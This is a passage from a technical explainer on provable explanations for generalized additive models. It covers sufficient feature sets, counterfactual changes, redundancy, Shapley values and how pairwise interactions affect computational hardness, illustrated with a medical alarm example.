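| Age | +1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Blood pressure | +1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Heart rate | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Temperature | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The score is 2.3, so the model raises an alarm. If we know only age and blood pressure, the other two features can lower the score by at most 1.0, to 1.3, so age and blood pressure together guarantee the alarm. Age alone doesn't, because the other three features could lower the score by 2.5, to −0.2. Changing age could lower the score more than changing any other single feature, so no other feature can guarantee the alarm by itself either. The smallest sufficient set therefore has two features.

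We can use the same column to answer the second question. Changing age alone leaves a score of at least 0.3, but changing age and blood pressure can lower it to −1.2. Someone would therefore have to change two features to stop the alarm.

The algorithm only has to find each curve's lowest point, sort the possible drops and add them up. For a patient without an alarm, it uses the highest points instead. If each curve is stored as a table of 20 heights, the algorithm checks 20 numbers to find its lowest point. The method works because, in a first-order model, each curve can reach its lowest point whatever values the other features have.

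These guarantees cover every combination of values, including some that no patient could have. For example, if a very low blood pressure never occurs with a normal heart rate, the smallest sufficient set may contain more features than a doctor needs to know.

### The main results

*Additive Models Explained* covers GAMs of order one whose components are splines, neural networks or boosted trees. The table summarizes results for the two kinds of input that differ most.

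| Question | Small fixed set of values, any GAM | Continuous values, splines | Continuous values, neural networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set that guarantees a prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest change that reverses it | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Redundant features | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values of the score | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values of a yes-or-no decision | Hard | Hard | Hard |

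Questions marked "easy" in the table take time that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. For splines with continuous inputs, calculus gives the minimum of each cubic piece. Neural networks have no such formula, and finding a network's lowest output can be hard even when it has only one input.

Redundancy is a different kind of question because it depends on the decision threshold. If the temperature curve in the example runs from −0.2 to +0.2, temperature can change a decision only if the other terms can add up to at least −0.2 but less than 0.2. With many features, checking whether any combination of their values gives a total in that range resembles the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

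With continuous splines, the total changes continuously, so it can't skip the values in the gap. Unless the model makes the same decision for every input, a feature is then redundant only if its curve is flat.

### Why Shapley values depend on the output

*Additive Models Explained* assumes that features are independent. Under that assumption, a feature's Shapley value for a first-order score is the height of its centred curve, so a computer needs only one table to find it. The paper treats this as the regression case, but it also applies to the log odds of a classification model.

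In classification, the model's decision is yes when the score is at least 0. When some features are unknown, the expected decision is the share of their possible combinations that give a yes. This share depends on all the unknown features together, so it can no longer be calculated by averaging each curve separately. With 30 unknown yes-or-no features, there are about a billion combinations to count.

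Rounding makes the count manageable. If each of the 30 features adds between 0 and 2 to the score, in steps of 0.01, there are only 6,001 possible totals. A computer can count the combinations that give each total by adding one feature at a time, which takes about 360,000 additions instead of a billion separate sums. Shapley values require more such counts but remain practical to compute. *Additive Models Explained* recommends rounding a model's numbers when exact calculations would take too long. The list of totals also shows whether a feature is redundant, because it shows whether the other features can add up to a total in the gap around the threshold.

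### What hardness means for a fitted model

A hardness result means that no method is fast for every possible model, unless a widely held assumption is false. Questions about a particular fitted model can still be easy, as the first two are for an EBM. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, and the default limit of 1,024 bins per curve, an algorithm can find the minimum of every curve by reading about 47,000 numbers.

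This is true even if the original feature is continuous, because the curve is flat within each bin. The sum of any number of ordinary one-feature trees with N cuts in total has at most N + 1 steps, and evaluating the sum once on each step gives its table. The hardness result for boosted trees can therefore hold only for a more general form of tree.

Neural components can be harder to analyze. Each added layer can double the number of peaks in a curve, so 30 layers could produce more than 500 million. But the networks used for single features are usually much smaller. The three-layer design of Agarwal and colleagues has 64, 64 and 32 units. If every unit uses the common ReLU activation, which is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, the curve has at most 65 × 65 × 33 = 139,425 straight pieces, which a computer can check one by one.

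In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use verification software, which can prove that a network's output stays above a given level throughout a range of inputs. For each feature, the algorithm narrows down the lowest output until it can rank the features with certainty by how far each could lower the output. It then searches the ranked list by repeatedly halving it, so 1,000 features require only about ten further checks. The guarantee covers inputs within a chosen distance of the case being explained.

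An older method starts with all the features and removes them one at a time as long as the prediction remains certain. In the alarm example, if it removed age first, the score could fall to 0.3. Removing any other feature could then stop the alarm, so the method would end with three features instead of two. In experiments, Bassan and colleagues found smaller sets than such methods did, in much less time.

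They also point out that the usual graphs of neural additive models can miss a narrow dip, because plotting software evaluates each network at a limited number of points. Someone relying on the graph could wrongly conclude that a prediction was safe. A table of bins doesn't have this problem because it shows every value.

### Interactions make guarantees harder

When a model has interactions, adding up the lowest value of each component can give the wrong answer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pairwise terms that share the feature x₂, with the other two features fixed.

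| x₂ | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive for either value of x₂, so the two fixed features guarantee a positive prediction. The two terms are lowest at different values of x₂, so adding their minimums gives −4, a score the model can't produce. An algorithm has to find the lowest total when each feature has the same value in every term.

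Finding a model's lowest score can be hard even if every feature has only two values. Suppose each feature seats a guest at one of two tables, and a heat map for each pair of quarrelling guests adds −1 when they sit apart. Finding the lowest score then means separating as many quarrelling pairs as possible, which is the NP-hard maximum cut problem. A GA2M can therefore be hard to analyse even when it is stored as small tables, whereas a first-order model stored the same way is easy to analyse.

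Refaeli and colleagues prove a stronger result for additive models with neural components. At some fixed interaction order, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted neural network. The search can take exponentially many verification checks, each of which can be hard.

They offer two ways around this. The first uses a stricter guarantee, which must hold even if a shared feature can take a different value in each component. In the example above, the two fixed features fail this test because the components could reach −4. Any set that passes gives a real guarantee, but it may be larger than necessary. The second finds the smallest set under the ordinary definition when the interactions are sparse and overlap little. In experiments on nine benchmarks, both gave much smaller sets than earlier algorithms, often in less time, and the models were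 more accurate than first-order ones.

Many readable GA2Ms should be sparse enough for an algorithm to answer questions about them exactly. If one feature appears in seven heat maps and its partners appear in no others, an algorithm can try each value of the shared feature and, for each one, find the worst value of each partner separately. Limiting the number of heat maps and their overlap therefore helps algorithms as well as people.

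Interactions are less of an obstacle for Shapley values of the score, because an algorithm can divide each component among its features separately. Mohammadi and colleagues do this for a Gaussian process model that includes interactions of every order. With 30 features, the model has about a billion components, but their special form lets the algorithm compute exact Shapley values without listing them, in time that grows only with the square of the number of features. An algorithm can therefore easily answer some questions about a model that is too large for a person to inspect.
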